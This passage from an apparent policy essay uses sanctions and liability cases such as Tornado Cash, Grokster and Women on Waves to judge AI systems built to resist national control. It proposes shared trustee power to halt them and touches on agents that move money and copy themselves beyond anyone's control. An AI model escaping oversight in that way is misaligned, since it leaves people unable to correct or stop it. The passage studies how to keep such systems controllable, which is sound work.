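Process is still the best of the three tests, because a good procedure can examine both purpose and use, but testing for purpose or use doesn't provide a procedure. The government giving the orders must also follow a fair process, however. The collective could petition OFAC for removal from the list only after the listing had taken effect. Anne Roth, who had kept a blog on the collective's servers since 2007 and advises a party in the German parliament, complained to Reddick that the decision came "without any judicial procedure".

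### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash had no bank account to freeze, and its software kept running despite every government action against its makers. Launched in 2019, it hides the origin of payments on the Ethereum blockchain, where every transfer is public. A user pays a standard amount into a shared pool and receives a secret code, which she later uses to withdraw the same amount to a new address. The software checks a cryptographic proof that she made one of the deposits, but the proof does not reveal which one. If 500 people have each paid in one ether, an observer with no other clues has a 1 in 500 chance of picking the right deposit.

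In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change the main pools, but they kept running the website that most people used to access the pools.

Some users had good reasons for secrecy, such as an American who wanted to donate to Ukraine without risking Russian retaliation. But criminals used the same pools, including North Korea's Lazarus Group, which OFAC said had laundered more than $455 million through them. In August 2022 OFAC added Tornado Cash and the addresses of its pools to its sanctions list. The website went down, the code-hosting company GitHub removed the project, and use fell sharply. The pools kept working because the computers that maintain Ethereum all run the same code.

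Six users, funded by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, challenged the sanctions. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them. The law OFAC relied on lets it block foreigners' property, and the judges held that code is not property if nobody can own it, change it or keep others from using it. They left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

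Authorities could reach the developers more easily than the code. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He had argued that he could not stop criminals from using software that ran by itself. The court found that he and his colleagues had designed it that way and that it worked as they intended. He appealed, and in February 2025 the court released him with an electronic tag while he prepared his case.

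American prosecutors charged another founder, Roman Storm, in 2023. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the other two charges. A third founder, Roman Semenov, has not stood trial.

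Weeks after Storm's conviction, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code "without ill intent" is not a crime. He added that the department would not bring new charges of unlicensed money transmission against developers of truly decentralised software that never takes control of users' money. This gives developers some reassurance, but a later administration could change the policy.

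Besides the incapacitation gap that Hu and Rong describe, the case shows a problem with incentives. The appeals court protected the pools because nobody could change them. If the developers had kept the power to fix or stop them, the pools would have looked more like property, and the sanctions might have stood. A builder who looked only at that ruling would conclude that it is safer to give up that power.

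The Dutch judgment, by contrast, implies that builders who give up control can still be held responsible for that decision. That seems the better rule for AI agents that nobody can stop, since otherwise the builders of the most dangerous systems would face the least liability. Taken too far, though, it would make anyone who publishes an open-weight model responsible for every crime later committed with it. Under a fairer version, liability would depend on whether the builders could have foreseen serious harm and prevented much of it without ruining the system for honest users. A charity that published a small medical model after careful testing should not be liable under this test, but the makers of an agent that can move money and copy itself would find it much harder to defend their decision.

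### The inducement test in *Grokster*

American copyright law offers another way to limit a builder's liability. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony could sell video recorders even though some customers copied films illegally, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. By 2005 Grokster and StreamCast were giving away software for sharing files directly between computers. Film and music companies sued, and their expert estimated that about 90 per cent of the available files were copyrighted.

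The Court ruled unanimously against the software companies in *MGM v. Grokster*. It did not abandon the Sony rule, but held that anyone who distributes a product with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright is liable for the infringement that results. The evidence has to show "clear expression or other affirmative steps". The Court pointed to three facts:

- the companies had courted former users of Napster, a service that the courts had already shut down for piracy
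- neither had tried to develop filters against infringement
- both earned more from advertising the more people used the software

The Court added that failing to filter would not be enough on its own for liability. In March 2026 it ruled similarly in a case involving the internet provider Cox, holding that a provider is not liable merely because it knows that some customers infringe.

Under this test, purpose is judged by internal messages, advertising and income as well as the builder's own statements. It would suit many AI cases. A developer who advertised a model as the best tool for fooling elderly bank customers would be liable, while one who published a general model that fraudsters later misused probably would not.

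The *Grokster* test works badly for the charity, which openly wants people to break the target state's law. The director has told patients how to get banned advice, which is very clear evidence of that purpose. She would lose in the target state's courts, even though her conduct is legal in her own country. The test can establish that someone meant to promote a breach of the law, but applying it presupposes that the law deserves to be obeyed, and supporters and censors disagree about that.

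The sanctions on Autistici/Inventati rest on a looser standard than either *Grokster* or ordinary American law on helping terrorists. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that the Islamic State's use of Twitter, Google and Facebook was not enough for a victim's family to sue the companies. The family had to show that the companies consciously took part in the attack. The collective's vetting makes its case less sympathetic than Twitter's, but OFAC did not have to prove its allegation in court before the listing took effect.

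### A ship off Portugal

Courts have sometimes protected people who tried to help others get around a national ban. Women on Waves, a Dutch foundation, sails to countries that restrict abortion. It usually holds talks in port and then takes women beyond territorial waters, where it can give them abortion pills under Dutch law. In August 2004, at the invitation of local groups, it chartered the *Borndiep* to visit Portugal, which then banned most abortions. The government barred the ship from Portuguese waters, citing health and maritime safety, and sent a warship to watch it.

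The foundation and two Portuguese associations took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled unanimously in February 2009 that Portugal had violated their freedom of expression. The court found no strong evidence that they meant to break Portuguese law during the visit. If the government feared that they would, the court said, it could have seized the medicines on board instead of turning away the ship. The court also rejected the argument that the activists could have made their case on land, because the way people choose to present an idea can be part of what they have to say.

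This reasoning supports the charity's case against a ban on its whole chatbot. But the judgment protected the spreading of information, not the supply of pills, so it would offer much less support to an AI agent that ordered medicines for patients.

The European Court is also the closest to a neutral judge in any of these cases. Portugal had agreed in advance to accept its rulings, and the panel included a Portuguese judge. But the court ruled more than four years after the ship had left, and after Portuguese voters had backed legal abortion in a referendum. The court cannot help people in the worst target states either, because Russia left the human rights convention in 2022, and China and Iran never belonged to it.

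### A licence for Iranians' communications

OFAC also decides which tools Americans may supply to people under sanctions. American sanctions ban most exports of services to Iran, and for years this inadvertently helped the Iranian government isolate its citizens. In September 2022, as Iran restricted the internet during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in custody, OFAC issued General License D-2. The license widened an earlier exception for communication tools and dropped the requirement that the communications be "personal", which had made companies cautious.

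The licence covers services that support communication over the internet, such as messaging, social media, video calls, online learning and automated translation. It also covers the cloud services behind them. A separate list of permitted software includes VPNs and other tools against censorship and surveillance.

It does not mention chatbots or general-purpose AI; OFAC issued it two months before ChatGPT appeared. An AI system that translates a message between two Iranians clearly fits. It is less clear whether a chatbot that explains a drug dose does, because the user is communicating with a machine. A lawyer could argue that the examples are not a complete list, or that the chatbot is a kind of online learning. An agent that earned money or made payments would fit much less well. OFAC can also license other tools case by case.

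The doubt will probably keep cautious companies out. Even a clear licence only permits a service, and Banca Etica's behaviour suggests that a firm allowed to serve a customer may still decide the risk is too high. OFAC could remove some of the doubt by naming medical, legal and educational chatbots in a new version of the licence.

In one respect, the licence is a better way to judge purposes than the listing of Autistici/Inventati, because builders can read which kinds of tool it permits before they start work. But Iranians had no part in writing it, and OFAC can withdraw it whenever American policy changes.

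### Five conditions for an acceptable system

These cases suggest five conditions that a jurisdiction-resistant AI system should meet before anyone funds or hosts it:

1. The system can do only what its purpose requires.
2. A named organisation in a country with independent courts answers for it.
3. Outsiders audit its answers and its security.
4. Trustees in several states share the power to halt it, and no single state can use that power alone.
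5. Its permission to operate expires unless an independent body renews it.

The fourth condition can make the power to halt the system both harder to capture and more reliable than if a single trustee held it. Suppose that any three of five trustees can halt the system, that the target state has a 10 per cent chance of coercing each one, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of failing to act when a halt is justified. If these chances are independent across trustees, the state has about a 0.9 per cent chance of coercing at least three, and a justified halt fails about 6 per cent of the time. With a single trustee, the figures would be 10 and 20 per cent.

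The weak assumption here is that the trustees are independent of one another. Banca Etica did not act on an American order, but it depended on American card networks, as most banks do. A single OFAC listing could therefore lead the trustees' banks in five countries to stop serving them on the same day. The organisation should keep enough money for several months outside any one payment system, and the trustees should have a rule for what happens to the AI system if sanctions hit them all.

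The table applies the conditions to three invented systems. The first is a small model that a medical association publishes and rural midwives keep on their phones. The second, which an exile group runs on foreign servers, shows protesters which streets the police have closed and sends messages to their lawyers. The third is a self-sovereign agent that collects donations for political prisoners' families, holds the money itself and pays for its own computers.

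| Condition | Midwives' guide | Protest assistant | Relief agent | Lever for the target state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | Yes, medical answers only | Partly, because it sends messages | No, it controls money | Little, unless the state helps define the limits |
| Named body | Yes | Yes, if the exiles register abroad | No | Threats to relatives, lawsuits, sanctions |
| Outside audit | Yes, before each release | Yes, if auditors see no users' data | Of the code, but nobody must fix it | Informers among the auditors |
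| Shared power to halt | Only over new versions | Yes | No | Coercion of trustees |
| Expiry date | A warning on old advice | Yearly renewal | Possible, if the code enforces it | Blocking or delaying renewal |

The midwives' guide is acceptable even though nobody can halt existing copies, because it is as limited and as easy to check as the nurse's copy of the charity's model. The association should be liable for careless mistakes in the version it published, but not for what someone else adds to a copy. A strict expiry date would be a mistake, because if the phones needed a new code each year, the target state could shut down the internet and wait for every copy to stop. A warning that the advice is old would protect patients without giving the state that power.

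The protest assistant is harder to judge. False news about a closed street could send marchers towards the police, and a government that gained access to the system could spread such news deliberately. The exile group would need to correct errors within minutes, so it should be able to pause the service in an emergency, and the trustees should decide whether the pause continues. The group should also be liable for negligence in its host country. Registration exposes it to the same pressure that closed Autistici/Inventati, and to threats against relatives at home. Citizens of the host country could partly address this by serving as the legal directors while the exiles write the guidance anonymously. The auditors should check that the service keeps no list of users, and should report weaknesses privately before publishing anything.

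The relief agent should not go ahead in this form because, although its purpose is as good as the others', it has the fewest ways to correct a mistake. If an informer added false names to the list of families, the agent could keep paying the police, and a bereaved family left off the list would have nobody to ask. Instead, several trustees in different countries could jointly control the donations and pay the families, using software to keep recipients' names from the banks. This would give the target state people to threaten, but it would have to coerce several of them to stop the payments.

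A panel of doctors, lawyers and people who have lived under censorship could decide whether a system meets the conditions and publish its reasons. The courts of the country where the organisation is registered could review the panel's decisions. The sponsor state should not decide alone, because OFAC's record shows how easily foreign policy can determine the outcome. The target state should be able to submit evidence but not vote. The panel would need the power to refuse systems that its own funders like. Builders who reject even this much outside judgement could not give patients a good reason to trust them.
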